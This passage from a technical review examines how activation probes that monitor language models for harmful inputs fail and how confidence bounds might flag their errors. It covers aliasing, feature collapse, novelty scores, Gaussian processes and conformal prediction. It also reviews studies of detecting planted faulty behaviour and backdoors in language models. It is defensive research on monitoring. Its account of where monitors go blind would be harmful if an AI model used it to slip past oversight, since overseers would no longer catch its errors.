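The relationship weakens when these conditions fail. In simulations, the variation explained fell to 84% when the classes were unbalanced to different degrees and to 67% when they were hard to separate. On real activations, it fell to 79% when the new probe used the difference between the two classes' average activations.

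A low similarity, together with an accurate new probe, shows that the old probe ranks the new inputs by something other than what now predicts the label. The cause could be aliasing, where the old direction merged inputs that differ in the relevant way. But the relationship between activations and label could also have changed, so a low similarity does not by itself show aliasing.

A developer also can't use the measure as an advance warning, because fitting the new probe requires labelled examples of the new inputs. With those labels, the developer could compute the old probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that a method for finding directions without labels could supply the new probe, but they leave this to future work.

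## Building a confidence bound from the full set of activations

A deployed monitor has no labels for new inputs, so any warning about an input must come from that input's activations and from data the developer collected earlier. MoBLeS produces such a warning by comparing the projection's estimate with an interval computed from the full state. To do the same for a probe, a developer must first decide what counts as the full state.

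### Choosing the full space

The simplest full set of activations to use is the layer that the probe reads. The probe's score is then a projection of the same numbers that the check uses, as in MoBLeS. If the probe averages over tokens, the check should use every token's activations separately. In Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, a harmful request hardly changed the average, so a check that used only the average would miss it too.

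Adding layers can recover a distinction that one layer has lost, as in the sarcasm example. But 32 layers with 4,096 activations each give 131,072 numbers per token, and every bound gets worse as the dimension grows. Developers can instead score each layer separately and combine the scores. *Igeood* (2022) uses a weighted sum and fits the weights to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar examples, so the developer needs some unfamiliar examples in advance.

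The input text is the most complete description, since the network computes all its activations from it, but simple distances between texts are a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" can reverse what a sentence means, and a paraphrase can keep the same meaning while changing every word. Activations are more useful for a bound because the network has already arranged its inputs by properties that help it predict text. However, the network could also give nearly the same activations to inputs that a monitor needs to distinguish.

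### Whether different prompts keep different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, are *injective* with probability 1, meaning that no two different prompts produce exactly the same activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. The result holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

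The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (very smooth), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They also show that gradient descent cannot move a continuous distribution of weights onto a set with no volume. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

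They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with identical activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations of all the tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

Storing activations at low precision can undo this separation. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no two prompts with matching activations in Llama and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits gave a few prompts the same activations, mostly in the deepest layers. A developer who compresses stored activations to save memory could therefore create aliasing in the check itself.

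Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true but helps little in building a bound, because a similar argument applies to a single number. If a finite set of prompts all have different activations, randomly chosen weights have zero probability of giving any two prompts exactly the same weighted sum. By this standard, a typical probe's score would also identify the entire prompt, and perceptual aliasing would hardly exist.

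A bound based on a limited number of labels relies on the assumption that inputs with similar activations have similar labels. Inputs that need different answers must therefore have activations that are far enough apart, and some do not. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with one billion parameters, different tokens in nearly identical contexts can have almost indistinguishable activations. The effect was strongest for numbers, where it persisted into the last layer. A check on those activations might therefore fail to distinguish a request for a safe dose from a request for a dangerous one. Von Strauss also found that with longer prompts, the activations of the least sensitive pairs moved less for each token that differed.

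### Feature collapse

Image classifiers can fail in a more damaging way, called *feature collapse*, by mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezes the plane almost onto a line, because only the position along that line helps tell the clusters apart. A point far from both clusters in the plane can then land among the features of one cluster, so no distance computed from the network's features will reveal that it is unfamiliar.

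They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty could separate these photographs from pictures of house numbers. One method classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly, but its uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. With a constraint against collapse, the AUROC was 0.959. A second method's AUROC was 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained versions also used a different network design, which may explain part of the gain.

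Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the constraint as

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a distance between inputs, h(x) is the list of features for input x, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the features a long way. Developers have to encourage this property during training. For a finished language model, they can only choose which layer to read.

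High accuracy does not identify a good layer, because two networks can perform equally well when only one has collapsed (*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty*, 2022). *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to *neural collapse*, in which a trained classifier places all the inputs of a class at almost the same point. This can also happen in intermediate layers, so using an earlier layer does not always avoid the problem. A general language model should be less prone to it than a ten-class image classifier, since it has to predict many different continuations.

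### Novelty scores

A *novelty score* measures how unlike the training data an input is. The most common one is the *Mahalanobis distance*, whose square is

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for the input, μ is the average over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula divides each deviation from the average by the usual spread in that direction, which is a natural measure if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a separate average for each class with a shared covariance matrix, and takes the distance to the nearest class average. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a refinement that first rescales every list of activations to length 1, which makes their distribution closer to Gaussian.

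A harm monitor would have one average for harmful inputs and one for harmless inputs. Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves a weighted sum of the activations, which is the best possible linear probe under the Gaussian assumption. The difference between the two squared distances therefore predicts the label, and the smaller distance measures how familiar the input is.

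The *relative* distance, one of several variants listed in *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025), cannot add anything to such a probe. It subtracts the squared distance to the overall average from the squared distance to the nearest class. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute equally to both terms and cancel. With only two classes and exact covariances, the result depends on h only through the weighted sum that the probe already computes.

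Nearest-neighbour scores do not need the Gaussian assumption. The developer stores the training activations and scores a new input by its distance to, say, the tenth-closest one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses a related score, the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of activations around the input with the density around its neighbours. Both scores assume that distance in activation space reflects relevant differences between inputs.

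Another score measures how far an input lies outside the main directions of the training data:

r(h) = ‖(h − μ) − UUᵀ(h − μ)‖

The columns of U are the leading principal components, so r(h) is the length of the residual after projecting onto them. This works if training inputs vary in few directions and problematic inputs vary in others.

These scores use the labels only to compute the class averages. They estimate whether the probe was trained on similar examples, not whether its own score is right.

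### Uncertainty in the probe's weights

A developer can also ask how precisely the training data determine the probe's weights. Let M be the sum of the products hᵢhᵢᵀ over the training inputs plus λI, where λ is the strength of regularization and I is the identity matrix. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove that with probability 1 − δ, the prediction for every h is within

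√(hᵀM⁻¹h) × [ R √(2 ln(√(det M / λᵈ) / δ)) + √λ S ]

of its true mean. Here d is the number of activations, R measures the noise in the labels and is 1/2 for labels of 0 and 1, and S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector. The bound holds for all inputs and all sample sizes at once. The bandit algorithm OFUL relies on the same kind of bound.

Only the first factor depends on the input. Suppose a probe reads two activations, and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The second entry is smaller because the second activation hardly varied in training. The first factor is 0.1 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for the input (0, 1), so the interval is ten times as wide in the direction with little data.

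The Bayesian version assumes the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero with variance τ². If the noise has variance σ², then after training the variance of the prediction is σ²hᵀM⁻¹h, with λ = σ²/τ². *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses this kind of regression to predict each layer of a language model from the previous one, after reducing the number of dimensions. If the probe ends in the function σ(·), a common approximation weights each training input by p(1 − p), where p is its score. The interval then applies to the weighted sum before σ(·) converts it to a probability.

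These intervals are closely related to novelty scores. If the activations have mean zero and λ is zero, M equals the covariance matrix times the number of training inputs n. The first factor, which does not depend on the labels, is then D(h)/√n, so the interval is widest for the inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distance.

The bigger limitation is the assumption that the true probability is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. An input is harmful with probability 0.9 if the two signs match and 0.1 if they differ. A linear model can't represent whether the signs match, so its best fit is 0.5 for every input. With 10,000 labels, an approximate 90% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.51 everywhere, and more data won't widen it. This is the same confident error as with Chrisman's robot, although here the full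 set of activations contains the information needed to get the probability right.

MoBLeS compares two estimates, but a probe with a weight for every activation is already the full-space linear fit, so there is no second estimate to compare it with.

### Predictors that can be nonlinear

A predictor that treats the four combinations separately would catch this error. Each combination has about 2,500 labels, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about 0.9 ± 0.024 or 0.1 ± 0.024. The probe's score of 0.5 lies far outside both.

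With real activations there are no such tidy groups, so the predictor has to borrow labels from similar inputs. A *Gaussian process* does this with a function k, the *kernel*, that measures similarity, for example

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Let K contain the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, k(h) the similarities between the new input and each training input, and y the labels, measured relative to a baseline. The prediction and its variance are

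m(h) = k(h)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(h) = k(h, h) − k(h)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(h)

The monitor could flag an input when the probe's score differs from the prediction by more than, say, 1.645 √v(h). The variance v(h) does not depend on the labels, so the width of the bound alone is another novelty score. Aliasing can be detected only by comparing the probe's score with the prediction, so this comparison is the closest counterpart to MoBLeS.

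The interval is valid only if the probability varies as smoothly as the kernel assumes. If the length ℓ is too large, the Gaussian process averages over inputs that it should keep apart, as the low-dimensional monitor does. If ℓ is too small, almost no labelled examples count as similar to a given input, and the interval is wide almost everywhere.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, adapted the method to activations and yes-or-no labels. Their probe shows whether a prediction is near 0.5 because similar examples have conflicting labels or because there are no similar examples. They compared it with 100 linear probes fitted to different resamples of the data. When the labels were coin flips, the linear probes gave extreme average predictions after eight or more examples, while the Gaussian process's predictions stayed near 0.5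 and became more certain.

However, their kernel is based on the angle between two lists of activations, so the predictor is linear in rescaled activations. In the example with four combinations of signs, all the inputs have the same length, so rescaling changes nothing and this predictor would also predict 0.5. Detecting that kind of aliasing requires a nonlinear kernel such as the one above.

Gaussian processes are also slow to fit, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of training inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare two approximations. One replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random features, which makes the predictor linear in those features. The predictor's uncertainty can then shrink towards zero even in regions without data. In their example, the interval in such a region was wide with 1,000 training points but very narrow with a million. The other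 approximation summarizes the training data with a small number of representative points and avoids this problem.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any score into a statement with a guaranteed error rate. The developer sets aside n familiar inputs and computes their novelty scores s₁ to sₙ. A new input with score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If four of the 999 inputs set aside score at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A monitor that flags every input with p ≤ 0.01 will flag at most 1% of familiar inputs on average. This assumes only that later familiar inputs are *exchangeable* with those set aside, meaning that their order carries no information, so the activations do not have to be Gaussian.

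*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) converts each layer's Mahalanobis distance into a p-value and combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Unlike the weighted sum in *Igeood*, this does not require unfamiliar examples. Because the layers' p-values are not independent, the combined score must itself be compared with scores from familiar inputs.

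The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors. Conformal prediction can also produce sets of labels that contain the right one at least 90% of the time, but only on average over inputs. In the earlier example, predicting "harmful" for every input scored 0.95 would meet this guarantee, even though the prediction is right only half the time for the coin-flip inputs.

### The cost of dimension

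Using more activations gives a bound more chances to detect a problem, but it also adds noise. If 4,096 activations are Gaussian and their mean and covariance are known exactly, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.

Suppose an input is ordinary in every direction except one, where it is six standard deviations from the average. That direction contributes 36 to the squared distance instead of the usual 1, but the extra 35 is much smaller than the ordinary variation of 90. The table shows how often such an input's distance would exceed a threshold that flags 1% of familiar inputs.

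| Dimensions | Mean of D² | Standard deviation | Threshold | Shifted inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 76 | 81% |
| 500 | 500 | 32 | 576 | 10% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90 | 4,310 | 2.5% |

With all 4,096 dimensions, the distance would catch half of these inputs only if the shift reached nearly 15 standard deviations. The shift is still present in the activations, but the sum of squares obscures it. Checking each principal component separately, with a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations, would also give about 1% false alarms and would catch a six-standard-deviation shift along any one component. This check would miss a shift of the same size spread evenly over all the components, because each component would move by less than 0.1 standard deviations. A novelty score also reduces the activations to one number, so it has aliasing too, and familiar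 and unfamiliar inputs can get the same score.

Estimating the covariance makes the problem worse. With 1,000 training inputs, the estimated covariance matrix covers at most 999 directions and has no inverse. *Igeood* mentions the usual remedy, a *pseudo-inverse*, which ignores the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,097. No training input varied in those directions, so a deviation there should be the clearest sign of novelty, and the distance outside the main directions would include it.

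With 8,192 training inputs the inverse exists, but it fits the training data too closely. The average squared distance is about 4,096 for the training inputs and about 8,200 for new inputs of the same kind. A threshold based on the training inputs would flag almost every new input, so developers should set the threshold on separate data, as conformal prediction does.

Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods also work less well with many activations. With 10,000 training inputs and 4,096 Gaussian activations of equal variance, the closest training input to a new input is only about 4% closer than a typical one. A Gaussian process then has no close examples to learn from.

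The width of the interval around a linear probe's prediction depends on the ratio of labels to dimensions. The next table gives the half-width of an ordinary 90% interval for a typical new input. It assumes that the linear model is right, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their true mean, and the activations are independent and equally variable.

| Labels | Dimensions | Half-width |
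|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.08 |

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the first two intervals are nearly useless. The bound from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is much wider because it holds for all inputs at once. With λ = 1 and 100,000 labels, its half-width is about 22 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.28 for 50 dimensions.

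Regularization narrows the intervals, partly by assuming that the weights are small. With 5,000 labels, 4,096 dimensions and λ = 5,000, the Bayesian half-width falls from 1.75 to about 0.58. Without any labels, the assumption already gives a half-width of about 0.74, so the data account only for the drop from 0.74 to 0.58.

Regularization helps more when the activations vary mainly in a few directions, as they often do. The average of hᵀM⁻¹h over the training inputs equals an *effective dimension* divided by the number of inputs. A principal component whose squared values add up to s contributes s/(s + λ) to the effective dimension. If s is 10,000 for 50 components and 10 for the other 4,046, and λ = 1,000, the effective dimension is about 86. However, regularization builds in the assumption that directions with small s have little influence on the label, so the model will usually miss a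 distinction stored in them.

A developer can also keep an intermediate number of dimensions, say 50, many more than the probe's one but few enough for the available labels. Johnston and colleagues tried a Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components. For another score, they had too few examples for the number of dimensions, so they first projected the activations onto the directions that the training data covered. But the top principal components reflect variance, which may have little to do with harm. Directions fitted to the labels are more relevant, but they tend to preserve the same training distinctions as the probe. Either way, the check misses any aliasing that the intermediate projection shares with the probe.

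Using fewer dimensions also saves time. Zabolotnyi and colleagues found that, on a Llama model with seven billion parameters, computing Mahalanobis distances for one batch of inputs took 7.5 seconds, while a linear probe took 0.03 milliseconds.

### Familiar inputs with wrong scores

Even a perfect novelty score would catch only some of a probe's errors, because the probe can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that an input's familiarity and its label's uncertainty are separate quantities and that a system needs to model both. The table shows what a perfect novelty score would do in each case.

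| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | No flag, and none needed | **No flag, so the error goes unnoticed** |
| New input | Unnecessary flag | Flag, and the error is caught |

Mukhoti and colleagues found the same limit with handwritten digits. They trained a network on both clear and ambiguous digits. The density of the training data around an input's features separated both kinds of digit from pictures of clothing, but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, because the network had been trained on both.

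The coin-flips scored 0.95 and the four combinations of signs belong in the top right-hand cell because they are familiar from training, however common they become later. A flexible full-space predictor can flag such inputs if it has enough labelled examples near them, and those examples are hardest to get for rare kinds of input.

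## Testing whether full-activation scores catch a probe's errors

A developer can compute a distance or an interval from the full activations for any input, but only a test on labelled inputs can show whether these measures identify the probe's errors. The test also needs to compare them with simple alternatives, such as the probe's own score, which already gives some idea of which decisions to distrust.

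### A test design

The test set should include familiar kinds of input that the developer held out of training, and new kinds that were not used in any fitting. It should also include a minority that the developer knows the probe merges with a larger group, like the coin-flips scored 0.95. The developer can find such a minority by estimating grouping loss, or create one by keeping its examples rare in the training data.

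For each input, the developer records whether the probe's decision was right. The *error AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong decision above a random right one. A more practical measure is the error rate that remains after the developer sets aside the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 50% of inputs, since a slower check can handle only a limited share. The score should then compete with three alternatives:

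- The probe's own confidence, which sets aside the inputs whose scores are closest to the alarm threshold.
- Random abstention, which leaves the error rate unchanged on average and shows how much it varies by chance.
- Disagreement with a second predictor, such as a nonlinear probe on the same activations.

A probe might score 1,000 inputs at 0.95 when 900 are certain to be positive and 100 are coin-flips. If 50 of the coin-flips turn out negative, the probe is wrong on 5% of the inputs. Its confidence is the same for every input, so confidence has an error AUROC of 0.5. A score that perfectly picks out the coin-flips has an error AUROC of 0.97, and setting aside the 10% of inputs it ranks highest removes every error. A distance score does no better than confidence if the coin-flips are as close to the training average as the other inputs.

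The developer should report each group separately, because a high pooled AUROC can hide a failure in a small group. Pooling can also make a weak score look useful, as it did for Mishra and colleagues' physics probe. For example, suppose a probe is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, and the test set has equal numbers of both. A score that separates new from familiar inputs but ranks errors at random within each group would have a pooled error AUROC of 0.72.

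Some shortcuts are specific to a dataset. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tries to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong, by measuring how far each step's activations are from those in successful runs. In the study's benchmark, the harmful step tends to come near the end, so a baseline that uses only a step's position can exploit this pattern. For a probe, the equivalent baselines would use only the prompt's length, language or topic.

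### Distance compared with confidence

Gogulapati, in *ShiftGuard* (November 2026), ran the familiar-input part of this test on an image classifier that got 708 of 10,000 test photographs wrong. The network's confidence was the highest probability it gave to any class. The distance score measured how far an image's features were from the average for the predicted class, after scaling each feature by its spread. A third score combined this distance with the confidence and the entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities. The table shows how many errors remain among the accepted images.

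| Share set aside | Confidence | Distance | Combined | Random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 283 | 461 | 286 | 637 |
| 20% | 98 | 269 | 171 | 566 |
| 30% | 43 | 157 | 111 | 496 |
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 | 354 |

The error AUROC was 0.92 for confidence alone, 0.82 for distance alone and 0.88 for the two combined, so adding distance to confidence made the ranking worse. It worsened most among the images the network was most confident about, which are the ones a check on confident errors would have to rank. Gogulapati suggests that confidence hardly varies among these images, so noise in the distance can easily reorder them. The result comes from one network and one training run. The distance also ignored correlations between features, so a true Mahalanobis distance might have done better.

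Zabolotnyi and colleagues did test Mahalanobis distances, on five language models they fine-tuned to classify text. The next table gives the error AUROC on film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative, with the three largest models listed first.

| Model | Distance | Relative distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
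| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.611 | 0.824 | 0.852 |
| ELECTRA | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.856 |
| RoBERTa | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.818 |

Across all seven datasets, neither distance beat confidence on any of the three larger models. The relative distance came closer, but with two classes it is highest for inputs near the boundary between them, so it behaves much like low confidence.

Training on the model's mistakes worked better. Zabolotnyi and colleagues copied the classifier's final layer and trained the copy further to predict which answers were wrong. The copy had the highest error AUROC in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, including 0.887 for Llama-2 on the film reviews. The activations contained information about errors that the classifier's own confidence did not reflect, but extracting it required training on labelled mistakes.

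*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, at every size above 410 million parameters, a model's confidence in its output also matched or beat activation probes at detecting false statements the model made up. The paper still recommends combining the two, because they are partly independent.

Gogulapati and Zabolotnyi's group both tested on data like the training data, where even a perfect novelty score would miss errors. Their results are a reason not to replace confidence with distance on familiar inputs, but they don't show how well distance works on unfamiliar ones.

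### Planted behaviour in language models

Johnston and colleagues (April 2025) came closer to testing a merged minority. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names, such as Bob. The tasks ranged from arithmetic to the populations of cities. A monitor that checks only whether the model usually answers correctly would treat both kinds of prompt alike.

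The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and were tested on the hardest quarter, with new names of both kinds. Some detectors used the Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor of the activations. Others used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many rarely active features), or the change in the model's answer after rephrasing.

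The average AUROC for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On some tasks, Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the detectors were still close to chance on those tasks.

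The choice of score mattered less than the choice of task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a sparse-autoencoder score. These detectors apparently separate inputs in much the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an input is safe. The scores based on effects on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation scores did not improve detection. No detector did well when the squared distance between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt was below about 1% of the total variance.

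A shortcut had also inflated earlier results. In the original datasets, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. When the datasets included more names, detection by Mahalanobis distance on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

These AUROCs measure how well a score detects a change in how the model answers, which differs from detecting errors because the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where the rule was right and 0.807 where it was wrong. It therefore detected the change whether or not the answer was wrong. This is useful for investigating a model, but a developer who wants to catch errors would count many flags as false alarms.

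*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the paper on these experiments, concludes that such detectors may suit low-stakes uses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.98 for language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its method estimates how strongly trusted examples influence the model's output on a new input, and it still worked when attackers disguised the activations. However, a planted trigger is a clearer anomaly than two ordinary kinds of prompt that happen to get the same score.

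### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors are unsuitable even for finding new inputs. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

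One network was trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance picked out dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This is another case of feature collapse, since training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

To separate the causes of failure, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and new images. This classifier's errors show roughly how much information the features lack. On several larger image models, a distance that used only the most useful directions beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But finding those directions required examples of the new images, and the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what new inputs to expect can't choose the directions in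 advance.

More data does not necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. When Li and colleagues modelled the uncertainty in a classifier's final layer, the uncertainty shrank as they added familiar images, and detection of unfamiliar ones got worse. The interval around a linear probe's score has the same weakness.

For a monitor, detecting the probe's errors matters more than detecting new inputs. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, confidence scores also accepted over 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. The scores clearly failed to detect novelty, but SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly, and accepting those would be correct.

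The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found probes that detected corrupted information in a chain of arithmetic steps almost perfectly but gave no information about whether the final answer would be right.

One reply to Li and colleagues is that some published failures may come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces a poor result on one benchmark to a class from the training data that had ended up among the supposedly new examples. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and it also reports a gap between detectors given new examples in advance and those that aren't.

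*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence for distance scores. The study tested guard models, language models trained to recognize unsafe behaviour, on kinds of misbehaviour not covered in their training. They consistently caught a larger share of it when combined with a Mahalanobis distance, with a measure of how unexpected the text was, or with both. The distance helped most on datasets whose activations lay furthest from the line between safe and unsafe examples. We expect the same for a linear probe, because its score ignores movement at right angles to its weights. The result is also compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, since the new inputs in these cases did have unusual features.

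### Disagreement with a second predictor

MoBLeS relies on disagreement between two estimates. In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) tested a similar signal in models that predict how changing two genes together affects a cell. The training data included each gene changed on its own but not the pair, so neither gene looks unfamiliar. Gao compared each model's prediction with an additive one, the sum of the two measured single-gene effects.

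The table gives results for a neural network called GEARS, from 75 evaluations. The AUROC measures how well each signal picks out the worst quarter of predictions. The other columns show how the average error changes after removing the predictions each signal ranks as riskiest.

| Signal | AUROC | 10% set aside | 20% set aside | 50% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with additive model | 0.989 | −12% | −19% | −38% |
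| Size of the predicted effect | 0.986 | −11% | −19% | −38% |
| Variation between copies of the model | 0.708 | −1% | −4% | −17% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.638 | −4% | −6% | −16% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.463 | −2% | +2% | +7% |
| Random | 0.508 | +2% | −1% | −6% |

Disagreement cut the error by 38%, while the Mahalanobis distance raised it by 7%. Random abstention happened to lower it by 6%, so the 7% increase may also be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the Mahalanobis distance did not help.

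The additive model was more accurate than GEARS in all 75 evaluations, which makes the result for disagreement less impressive. Using the additive model for everything would have cut the average error by 58% without setting any predictions aside. When the second predictor is much better than the first, the difference between them nearly equals the first one's error. The size of the predicted effect worked as well as disagreement and needs no second predictor. On the 20 genes with the strongest responses, the AUROC for disagreement fell from 0.990 to 0.619.

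A test of disagreement should therefore report the second predictor's own error rate. If the second predictor is more accurate than the probe on every group of inputs, the developer should replace the probe with it. Disagreement is more useful when each predictor is more accurate on some inputs, as in MoBLeS.

The closest counterpart to MoBLeS for a language-model probe would compute a confidence interval from all the activations and flag an input when the probe's score falls outside it. No published study appears to have tested this check. Gao's comparison uses no intervals, and Johnston and colleagues' detectors measure distance from normal activations without using any probe's score.

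The opposite-day experiment by Lampinen and colleagues would be a good starting point for a direct test. A developer could train a probe on 10,000 questions, 200 of them with the opposite-day instruction, and fit a nonlinear predictor with intervals to the same activations. If the predictor treats the 200 as one group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% interval with a half-width of about 0.09, narrow enough to expose a large error. The test should also rank inputs only by the size of the disagreement between the probe and the predictor, to check whether using the interval's width catches errors any better.

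### Choosing a threshold

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a slow program that simulates nuclear accidents. The network forecasts ten quantities, such as pressures and temperatures, over a 72-hour accident. They computed the average Mahalanobis distance between the network's forecast and the training data. If it exceeded a threshold, they used the full simulation instead, so a more cautious threshold can mean running the slow program more often. The check used only the forecast, not the network's activations.

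They set the threshold so that 40% of a calibration set would pass. On 550 other scenarios, it accepted 202 and sent 348, or 63%, to the full simulation. The network had failed badly on 18 of the 550, meaning that its forecast was worse than a constant equal to each quantity's average. The check caught all 18. Sending 63% of scenarios at random would catch about 11 of them on average and has only about a 0.02% chance of catching all 18, so the distance clearly carried information. With no failures among 202 accepted forecasts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

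1 − 0.05^(1/202) = 1.5%

This limit is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same scenarios.

The check was much worse at catching smaller but important errors. Some forecasts got the peak temperature at the core's exit wrong by more than 100 kelvin, or badly mistimed when the temperature crossed a critical level. Over four training runs, an average of 8.8% of the accepted forecasts had such an error. For the main run, the distance ranked these errors with an AUROC of 0.579, compared with 0.895 for the complete failures. A forecast can be wrong about one temperature while staying close to states that are common in the training data, and averaging over 72 hours can hide a short deviation. The developer therefore has to define an error before choosing a threshold, because how well the score works can depend on that definition.

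Labelled data can also be used to bound the error rate among accepted inputs. Gogulapati chose the most permissive threshold for which a statistical upper bound on that rate stayed below 5%. With entropy as the score, the network could accept 71% of test images when 250 labelled images were used to set the threshold, and 85% when 1,000 were used. With distance, 250 labels were not enough to certify any threshold, and 1,000 allowed the network to accept only 62%. A weaker score needs more labels to reach the same guarantee. The guarantee applies to the average over familiar inputs, so the error rate for a merged minority can still exceed 5%.

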